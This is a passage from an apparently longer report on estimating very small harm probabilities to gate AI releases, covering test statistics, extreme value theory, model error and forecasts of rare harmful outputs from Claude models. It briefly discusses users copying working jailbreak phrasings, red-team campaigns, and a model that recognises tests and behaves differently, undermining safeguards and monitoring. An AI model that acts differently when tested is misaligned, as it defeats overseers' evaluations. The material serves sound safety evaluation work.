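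A report must specify what it counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

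Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that doubts about independence can make further failure-free tests counterproductive. Suppose an assessor believes a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but suspects that the tests may be correlated. After millions of tests without a failure, even a system that good should have failed, so the results begin to favour the explanation that the tests keep repeating an easy case or that the testers are missing failures. Under the least favourable prior, the assessor's confidence in the system rises at first and then falls.

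Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults, since a perfect system would pass every test. Instead, it levels off below certainty. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that a system is perfect, and sees a 10% chance that the tests are correlated, can never be more than about 87.5% confident. A simple reactor shutdown program might be perfect, but few people would claim this of a large language model.

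Adaptive users cause a more serious problem, because they change which prompts the model receives. If a model fails on one in ten million randomly chosen phrasings of a dangerous request, a tester who tries three million random phrasings has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. But once a user finds a phrasing that works and posts it online, the failure rate among people who copy it could approach 100%. More generally, Kaur states mathematically that a test with no failures bounds the failure rate for prompts drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Without an assumption linking those prompts to real ones, Kaur's result gives no bound on the failure rate in use.

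The same caution applies to scaling a measured rate up to a whole service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate per query by the expected number of queries, and presents the result as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial use. Correlation alone does not change the expected number of failures, but a shift towards prompts that cause failures raises it.

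Testers can adapt too, and a skilled attempt to break a model can provide far more evidence than a fixed prompt. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing harm, to raise the odds as much when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

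The evaluator must know both success rates to use this result. Measuring the rate for unsafe models means running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The rate for acceptable models matters just as much, because if it were 85% instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than the single one in the example. Campaigns can therefore help distinguish an unsafe model from an acceptable one, but they do not yield a figure such as 10^-6 per use.

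### Two theorems about extremes

When a system has already caused losses, an evaluator knows their number and sizes, and can try to extrapolate from moderate losses to enormous ones. Two theorems of extreme value theory justify the attempt.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of many losses. Let M be the maximum of n independent losses from one distribution. Suppose that, for suitable constants c > 0 and d that depend on n, the rescaled maximum (M − d)/c settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, without collapsing to a single value. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, that distribution must be

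G(x) = exp(−(1 + xi·x)^(−1/xi)), wherever 1 + xi·x > 0

When xi is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The theorem plays the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. The form of the limiting distribution depends on the original distribution only through the shape parameter xi. Positive and zero values have the meanings given earlier, and a negative xi means that losses have a fixed upper bound.

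The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all losses above a high level u, not just the largest. Under the same condition, there is a scale s, which depends on u, such that

P(X − u > s·y, given X > u) → (1 + xi·y)^(−1/xi)

as u rises towards the largest possible loss. The right-hand side is the exceedance probability of the generalized Pareto distribution, and xi is the same number as in the theorem about maxima.

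Neither theorem gives the value of xi or how high u must be for the approximation to work. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that data from a normal distribution approach their limit, where xi is zero, so slowly that in practice analysts always estimate a negative xi. The theorems also assume a stable source of losses, but AI incident records mix models that developers replace every few months, and one flaw can cause many losses at once.

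### Peaks over threshold

The usual method, called peaks over threshold, applies the second theorem directly. The analyst chooses a level u, subtracts it from every loss above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. This produces estimates of the scale s and the shape xi. If a fraction q of all losses exceeds u, the loss with exceedance probability p is

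x(p) = u + (s/xi) × ((q/p)^xi − 1)

Suppose a record contains 1,000 losses, 50 of which exceed $10 million. The fit gives a scale of $5 million and a shape of 0.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 2. For the 1-in-100,000 loss, q/p is 0.05/0.00001, or 5,000. Its square root is 70.7, so the estimate in millions of dollars is 10 + 10 × 69.7, or about 700.

The estimate of xi has a standard error of about (1 + xi)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 50 excesses, this is 0.21. If the scale is held at 5, the 1-in-100,000 loss would be about 210 for a xi of 0.3 and about 2,800 for a xi of 0.7, and both values are within one standard error of the estimate. The table shows the 95% range and how it would narrow if a longer record gave the same fit.

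| Losses in the record | Losses above 10 | Standard error of xi | 95% range for the 1-in-100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.21 | 70 to 13,000 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.11 | 200 to 2,900 |
| 18,000 | 900 | 0.05 | 380 to 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 540 to 930 |

(When the analyst fits both numbers together, a high shape tends to come with a low scale, which makes the ranges slightly narrower.)

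In this example, estimating the 1-in-100,000 loss to within a factor of two takes about 18,000 losses, compared with the 1,000 in the original record. With a shorter record, the outcome of a gate can depend on which part of the range the rule uses. If the threshold caps this loss at 1,000, the original record passes when the rule uses the central estimate of 700 but fails by a wide margin when it uses the upper end of the range. The ranges account only for limited data. They assume that the generalized Pareto form is correct, and a wrong assumption can add a larger error.

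### Choosing the level, and the Hill estimator

If u is low, the fit includes many ordinary losses, which can bias it because the theorem holds only far out in the tail. Raising u reduces this risk but leaves fewer losses to fit, which increases the random error. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing u.

In one common check, the analyst plots the average excess over each level v against v and looks for the level at which the plot becomes straight. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher level v, with the same shape and a scale of s + xi × (v − u). The average excess over v is this scale divided by 1 − xi, provided that xi is below 1, so the plot should be a straight line above u. But in the worked example, only about two of the 1,000 losses would exceed 50, so the plot could provide almost no check on the curve between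 50 and 700.

Belzile and Davison compare methods on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, a far better record than any for AI harm. It contains 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. On the plot of average excesses, the line seems to settle near 50 mm, but an automated version of the same check chose 13.6 mm, the lowest candidate level. Depending on the method, estimates of the shape ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, equivalent to tail exponents of about 17 and 3.4. With maximum likelihood, the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changed with the level. This is reassuring, although the record covers nearly 140 summers, so estimating the 100-year event requires little extrapolation.

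The Hill estimator is a simpler way to measure a heavy tail. The analyst takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next largest loss below them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios:

estimate of xi = (1/k) × the sum of ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), for i from 1 to k

X_1 is the largest loss, X_2 the second largest, and so on. The method works because, if losses above some level follow an exact power law, the logarithm of the ratio of each such loss to that level has an exponential distribution with mean xi.

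The standard error is xi/√k, or 0.07 in the worked example, a third of the error from the generalized Pareto fit. The 95% range for the 1-in-100,000 loss shrinks to between about 220 and 2,300. This extra precision comes from assuming that the power law already holds exactly at 10. The example meets that assumption because its scale equals the shape times the level (0.5 × 10 = 5), but real losses may not meet it.

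The estimator's output doesn't clearly show when the assumption fails. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that the estimator always returns a positive number, even for lognormal data, whose true shape parameter is zero. An analyst who uses only this method will therefore find a power law in any set of losses. Adding the same fixed amount to every loss also changes the estimate, although it leaves the true tail exponent unchanged.

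Choosing k involves the same compromise as choosing u. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) notes that too small a k gives a large variance and too large a k is likely to give bias. Analysts often plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, but Belzile and Davison describe this as notoriously difficult because the plot tends to wander. According to *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011), no choice is best for every purpose. An insurer may reject bias when calculating a premium but tolerate it in a risk measure if the variance falls enough. For a harm threshold, the direction of the bias also matters because underestimating xi can let a dangerous system through.

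### Averages and ceilings

A regulator who limits expected harm, and estimates it by averaging past losses instead of fitting a tail, will usually underestimate it when losses are heavy-tailed. Nassim Taleb, who writes on the statistics of rare events, has long warned of this problem. Much of the true mean comes from losses so rare that most samples contain none of them. The few samples that do contain one have averages that are too high, by enough to offset the low averages across all possible samples, but an evaluator has only one sample.

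When losses follow a power law with an exponent a between 1 and 2, the chance that the average of a large sample falls below the true mean approaches 1/a, which is 67% for an exponent of 1.5 and 91% for 1.1. The shortfall can be large. With an exponent of 1.1 and a smallest loss of 1, the true mean is 11. A record of 300 losses has a 37% chance of containing no loss above the level that one loss in 300 exceeds, and its average will then be about 4.5.

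Recording more losses improves the estimate slowly. Some of the expected harm comes from losses larger than any the record is likely to contain. Halving that share takes eight times as many recorded losses when the tail exponent is 1.5, and 2,048 times as many when it is 1.1.

An analyst can instead estimate the exponent a and calculate the mean as a/(a − 1) times the smallest loss. This removes the tendency to understate the mean, but the result is very sensitive to the estimated exponent. The mean is 11 times the smallest loss for an exponent of 1.1, 21 times for 1.05, and infinite for 1. Fifty losses are too few to distinguish between these exponents. At an exponent of 1.1, xi (1/a) is 0.91 and its Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so the plausible range for xi includes 1, where the mean becomes infinite.

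Since real losses cannot be infinite, Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb build a ceiling into the calculation. If L is the smallest loss in the tail and H the largest possible one, they replace each loss x with

z = L − H × ln((H − x)/(H − L))

The transformed loss z is almost equal to the real loss x when x is far below the ceiling H, and it goes to infinity as x approaches H. Because the transformed losses have no ceiling, the analyst can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to them and then convert the result back into real losses, whose mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb call this mean the shadow mean, because it includes losses that are possible but absent from the record. They applied the method to deaths in wars, with the world's population as the ceiling.

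The method removes the infinite mean, but for exponents below 1 the estimated mean still depends heavily on the ceiling, as Chen and Wang warn. With an exponent of 1.5 and a smallest loss of 1, ceilings of a million and a billion both give a mean of 3.0, so an analyst who can show that the exponent is well above 1 does not need a precise ceiling. World population is an obvious ceiling for deaths, but for the financial damage from an AI system, any figure between a company's assets and the world's wealth might be defensible.

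### Why extrapolate at all

A tail estimate with a range as wide as 70 to 13,000 can still be better than none, because a release decision based only on observed losses treats the largest of them as roughly the worst that can happen. In the worked example, the largest of 1,000 losses would typically be about 85, while the fitted 1-in-100,000 loss is about 700. If 700 is correct, even the low estimate of 210 is closer to it than 85 is.

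The practical case for extrapolation is therefore that it improves on the alternatives. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* argues that modelling the tail separately can improve a forecast even when the model is crude. Its tool assumes a normal distribution up to a distance from the average that the user chooses, and a power law beyond it. Someone who disagrees with the chosen distance can change it and see how much the forecast moves. Critics can't test an evaluator's unexplained judgement that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" in this way. Researchers have since used extreme value methods to forecast language models' behaviour over far more queries than they tested.

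A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose the range of 70 to 13,000 is the best available and the assumptions behind it are sound. If the threshold caps the 1-in-100,000 loss at 50, the evaluator can block the system. If the cap is 20,000, the evaluator can allow it. If the cap is 500, the fit is too uncertain to decide, and the evaluator needs data on many more losses or a different kind of evidence.

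## How model error limits small probability estimates

A calculation that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that even an argument that looks watertight may have a hidden flaw, and that the chance of a flaw is usually far greater than one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

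P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. The total probability must also include the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. In one example, the report's figure is 10^-9, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds 10^-6, which brings the total to just over one in a million. A release limit of 10^-6 would allow the system on the report's figure but narrowly block it on the corrected one.

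Lowering the report's figure to 10^-12 would leave the total probability at 10^-6, because almost all of that total comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed. An argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore lower an evaluator's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by at most a factor of 1,000 from what it would be if the argument failed.

Doubt about an argument could raise or lower the estimate it supports, but it raises an estimate of 10^-9 because almost any other value is higher. The correction hardly matters for a moderate risk, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

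### How often arguments are flawed

Nobody has measured the error rate of risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. A statistical model of biomedical papers suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

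These figures make a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw plausible but don't establish it, because many rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion and some serious errors never lead to a retraction.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the background theory, the model that applies the theory to a case, and the calculation. The argument holds only if all three are adequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because his theory did not include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about.

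Their main case is particle collider safety. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis used natural collisions in space to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw.

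Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis after the collider had run for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was lower, at 10^-12 per year. The case therefore suggests that safety arguments are likely to contain flaws, but not that disaster is likely when they do.

For the larger collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must stay below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had justified a figure that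 low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for the collider, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference. A probability that small holds only if the assumptions behind it are correct, and no one can be that sure of them.

### Unknown parameters and heavier tails

Even when the analyst has chosen the right kind of distribution, uncertainty about its parameters raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known average and an unknown variance. The analyst estimates the variance from a limited number of observations, so many values remain possible. To predict the next observation, the analyst averages the normal curves for all these values, weighting each curve by the probability that its variance is the true one.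 Curves with a large variance get little weight, but they supply nearly all the probability far from the average.

The result is a Student t distribution. With a standard neutral prior, its density at a distance y from the average is proportional to

(1 + y²/(n·v))^(−(n+1)/2)

where v is the variance estimated from the sample. A normal tail falls faster than exponentially, but this one is a power law with exponent n. The table gives the chance of exceeding the average by 5 or 10 estimated standard deviations.

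| Observations behind the estimate | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^-4 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| Variance known exactly | 2.9 × 10^-7 | 8 × 10^-24 |

With 100 observations, treating the estimated variance as exact understates the chance of exceeding 5 standard deviations by a factor of four, and the chance of exceeding 10 by a factor of more than six million. This error arises even though the true distribution has a thin tail, and it is separate from the sampling error in the shape parameter described earlier.

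### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this effect to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption about two centuries from now. He sets today's consumption at 1 and calls future consumption, after climate damage, C. He assumes that the value of an extra unit is C^(−h), where h measures aversion to risk. If h is 2, people reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption would value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do now. The amount people today should give up is the average of C^(−h) over all possible futures, discounted for time.

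He also assumes that nobody knows the spread of the logarithm of C, that people learn about it from a finite number of observations, and that their prior probability of large spreads falls only as a power of the spread. The logarithm of C then has a power-law tail, as in the Student t example. For larger falls in log consumption, the probability shrinks as a power of the fall while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

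Weitzman makes the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society in effect dies, based on the value people place on avoiding that outcome. The minimum is about 0.01 of current consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, roughly the usual figure for a single human life, and about 0.001 if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, as this value rises without limit, so does the amount people should give up today, however many observations they have. If the chance of reaching the minimum were 1 in 10,000 in both cases, this outcome alone would add about 1 unit to that amount at the lower value and about 100 at the higher one.

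A limit on expected harm can have the same problem. Suppose losses from an AI service are lognormal with a median of 1, and the logarithm of the loss has an estimated standard deviation of 1. If that estimate were exact, the mean loss would be 1.65. If the estimate comes from any finite number of losses and the prediction accounts for its error, the predicted mean is infinite unless losses have a ceiling.

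| Losses behind the estimate | Mean, with losses capped at a million | Mean, with losses capped at a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Standard deviation known exactly | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The ceiling determines the answer with five losses but matters much less with ten, even though the theorem still applies once the ceiling is removed. In this example, a little data removes most of the practical problem if the lognormal assumption is correct, but an evaluator has no such data for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

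William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain outcomes. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), argues, among other objections, that Weitzman's measure of value has absurd consequences. Under that measure, people would do anything to avoid zero consumption, so they should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^-1,000,000.

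Nordhaus also checked whether economic disasters have tails heavy enough for the theorem. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, the tail exponent was about 4.2 for large falls in output per person and about 2.4 for the very worst falls. In his simplified version of the model, an exponent of 3 gives an infinite answer only if h is at least 4, and Weitzman considers an h of 2 plausible. But these disasters struck single countries, most of which could still trade abroad or receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

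Another reply is that the uncertain quantity may have an upper bound. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, and he cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a bound removes the infinity. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage a given temperature would do.

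The objection most relevant to gating is that the theorem does not include a choice between policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their enormous expected harm should not affect the choice between policies. Similarly, a release decision should depend on how much harm blocking the release would prevent, and some of the tail risk may remain even if the release is blocked.

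Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) accepts that the infinity in his theorem is easy to remove. He argues that the finite answer then depends on whether the analyst removed it with a ceiling on losses, a different prior or a different measure of value. He also denies that the theorem implies that catastrophe is inevitable or that economists should stop comparing costs and benefits. Nordhaus's objections refute a literal reading of the theorem, in which every open-ended risk justifies unlimited spending, but they do not help an evaluator whose choice of ceiling determines the result.

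### Worst cases without a chosen distribution

Instead of trusting one fitted curve, an analyst can calculate the highest probability that any plausible curve would give. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, start from a reference model fitted by extreme value theory and consider every distribution within a stated distance of it:

worst case = the largest P(X > x) among all P with distance(P, reference) ≤ d

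The usual measure of distance between the reference model and an alternative distribution P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation against the reference model when P is true. At a distance of 0.05, it takes about 60 observations on average to favour P by 20 to 1, so distributions this close are hard to rule out with a short record.

Blanchet and Murthy prove that this neighbourhood is too large for heavy-tailed problems because, however small d is, for a typical reference model it contains distributions with an infinite mean or variance. They prefer Rényi divergences of order above 1, a related family that penalises added probability far out in the tail more strongly. For a heavy-tailed reference model, the worst-case shape parameter is then the reference value times order/(order − 1). Order 2 doubles it, so a fitted shape of 0.5 becomes 1 and the mean becomes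 infinite.

The next table applies their formula to two small reference probabilities, with d set to 0.05.

| Reference probability | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler | Worst case, Rényi of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 6.4 × 10^-3 | 2.3 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-9 | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 7.2 × 10^-6 |

Cutting the reference probability by a factor of 1,000 reduces the worst case by less than half under the first distance, but by a factor of about 32 under the second. The choice of distance therefore matters as much as the original estimate, and an analyst has to justify that choice with knowledge from outside the data.

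The bounds are much tighter when the extrapolation is short. The standard method, applied to 48 years of rainfall maxima in south-west England, puts the 100-year daily rainfall at 98.6 mm, and Blanchet and Murthy's worst case at order 2 is 132 mm. They estimated the distance of 0.05 from the same 48 maxima, so it cannot reflect a change in the tail beyond the largest one. The worst case is not an absolute limit, since an alternative fit to the rainfall data has a 95% interval that reaches 147 mm.

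Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, avoid choosing a reference model. They assume only that the density curve is convex beyond some point, meaning that it falls ever more gently, as the tails of all the common distributions do. Their method estimates the curve's height and slope at that point and the probability beyond it. It then finds the convex tail consistent with these estimates that makes the outcome of interest as likely as possible.

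They tested the method on 100 samples of 200 draws each from a lognormal distribution, and compared it with intervals from generalized Pareto fits meant to cover the true value 95% of the time.

| Range | True probability | Average convex bound | Runs in which the convex bound covered the truth | Runs in which the fitted tail covered the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.1 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-2 | 94% | 62% |
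| 6 to 7 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 4.3 × 10^-3 | 100% | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 3.5 × 10^-6 | 2.3 × 10^-3 | 100% | 37% |

The convex bound is about five times the truth near the data and about 660 times the truth in the last row. Without assuming convexity, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% from 200 observations with none between 9 and 10, so the assumption tightens the bound by a factor of only about six. The fitted tails were much closer on average, but their stated confidence was wrong. Fitted tails can also fail closer to the data. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) tested them on gamma-distributed data, and their upper bounds covered the truth in between 65% and 91% of runs, depending on where between the 90th and 95th percentiles the target range began.

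Lam and Mottet also priced an insurance contract using 2,156 Danish fire losses. The contract pays the part of a loss above 50 million kroner, up to 150 million, and only seven of the losses exceeded 50 million. The fitted tail gave an expected payment of at most 0.23 million kroner per loss, while the convex bound was 1.99 million. They recommend the fitted tail to someone who needs only an order of magnitude, and the convex bound to someone who needs a guarantee.

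The guarantee fails if the tail has a bump. For example, an AI system might cause small losses until an attacker learns to copy one exploit across thousands of customers, and then cause very large losses, with few in between. Blanchet and Murthy tested a similar case, with no losses between 5 and 55. With 2,000 observations, standard methods often put the 1-in-1,000 loss far below its true value. Their own bound covered the true value, but they had to assume that the mean was finite, and they describe the result as conservative.

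### What a small estimate is still worth

The case for disregarding very small probability estimates is that the risk of disaster from a flaw in the supporting argument is far larger than the estimate, and nobody knows how large. Ord and colleagues concede that there is very little basis for choosing the chance of disaster given a flawed argument. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot list in advance the ways a language model might fail, so for AI the chance of a flaw may also be much higher than 1 in 1,000. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe cannot be below 10^-4. A developer who then reports 10^-9 has given a regulator almost no information about whether the system meets a limit of 10^-6.

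However, people do estimate some small probabilities successfully. Ord and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. A lottery operator's calculation might contain an error, but the records of past draws would still show that very few tickets win. Because of this separate evidence, a ticket's chance of winning is tiny even if the calculation is wrong. Dropping a pencil is safe for a related reason. No plausible mechanism connects it to a catastrophe, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

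Separate evidence can also reduce the chance that every argument fails. If two safety arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 10^-6. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, that chance rises to about 10^-4, still a tenth of the chance that a single argument fails. A safety analysis for the CERN collider used this structure, with each argument needed only if the earlier ones failed. It argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can observe.

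AI developers can combine safety arguments, for example that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that its safeguards would stop misuse, and that monitoring would catch what gets through. But a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could undermine all three.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management cannot avoid imprecise and contested estimates, because doing nothing is itself one of the options. It adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A flaw term of 10^-4 barely changes a risk estimate of 5%, so model error weakens a claim that a system is safe enough far more than a claim that it is too dangerous.

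The second position is stronger, provided that the evaluator states the lowest credible estimate. This minimum is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of harm given a flaw, and the evaluator needs to give reasons for both that others can dispute. If the minimum is above the limit, a more refined calculation cannot justify approval. Suppose the minimum is 10^-6. A safeguard that cuts the calculated risk from 10^-7 to 10^-9 then lowers the total by only about 9%, while a second team that halves the chance of a flaw lowers it by nearly half.

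Ord and colleagues recommend replicating risk estimates independently and having a "red" team try to demonstrate the risk while a "blue" team assesses it. They also suggest checking whether the method behind an estimate correctly predicts smaller, more common harms. Evaluators can already do this for AI models by forecasting how often a failure will occur in a large number of queries and then running the queries.

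## Experiments that forecast failures from tests without failures

The rule of three considers only whether each test passed or failed, so it gives the same bound for a thousand narrow passes as for a thousand easy ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test query came to causing a failure, then use the closest calls to forecast failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and their results are for Claude models from 2024, which are now several generations old.

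A developer can also estimate failure rates by running a model on a realistic sample of traffic. OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but still considers traditional evaluations crucial for tail risks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulations lose resolution as events become rarer.

### Fitting a line to the closest calls

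Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a given query makes a model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can estimate p by sampling many responses to the query. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise way to estimate very small values of p, and these estimates could be used in the same forecast.

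Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A p of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so extrapolating it never produces a probability above 100%.

They then take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

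ln S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment of n queries, the worst query should be about as rare as one in n. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

forecast score = −(ln n + b)/a

which converts back into a probability.

Suppose the fitted line puts p at 0.1% for the 1-in-100 query and at 1% for the 1-in-1,000 query. Between the two, −ln p falls by a factor of 1.5, and it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query is then 4.6% in a deployment of 10,000 queries, 13% in 100,000 and 26% in a million. Small changes in the test results can change the forecast substantially. If the line had put the 1-in-1,000 query at 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for a million queries would be 49%.

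Fitting a straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail (a shape parameter of zero). Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that trying more queries resembles training for longer. The analogy is loose, so the case for the line depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

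### What the forecasts measure

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, such as the 26% in the example. It matters most when users can copy the most effective phrasing from each other.

Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. To find it, the evaluator locates that level on the line and reads off the corresponding fraction of queries. In the example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about one query in 47 million.

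Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small chances accumulate over many queries. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulating a deployment, drawing most values of p from the test results and the most extreme ones from the line. Of their three quantities, aggregate risk is the closest to what a limit on the probability of a stated harm requires.

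### Forecasts for Claude models

The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would answer with one specific sentence containing the information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

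For worst-query risk, they divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from each test set with the matching deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. They call this the log-normal method because it makes −ln p lognormal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

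| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(The figures for behaviour frequency use the probability of a key word in the sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually too small to pass any useful level. Those for aggregate risk use tests of 1,000 queries and deployments of up to 500,000.)

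An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a better figure, 86%, but for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

For a gate, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but barely changed the log-normal fit's error, because that fit depends mostly on ordinary queries.

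Many of these errors would not affect a real decision. The probability of one exact sentence is often tiny, and Jones and colleagues plot their results on axes that reach down to 10^-40. A forecast of 10^-30 is good enough for any gate even if the true probability is 10^-28.

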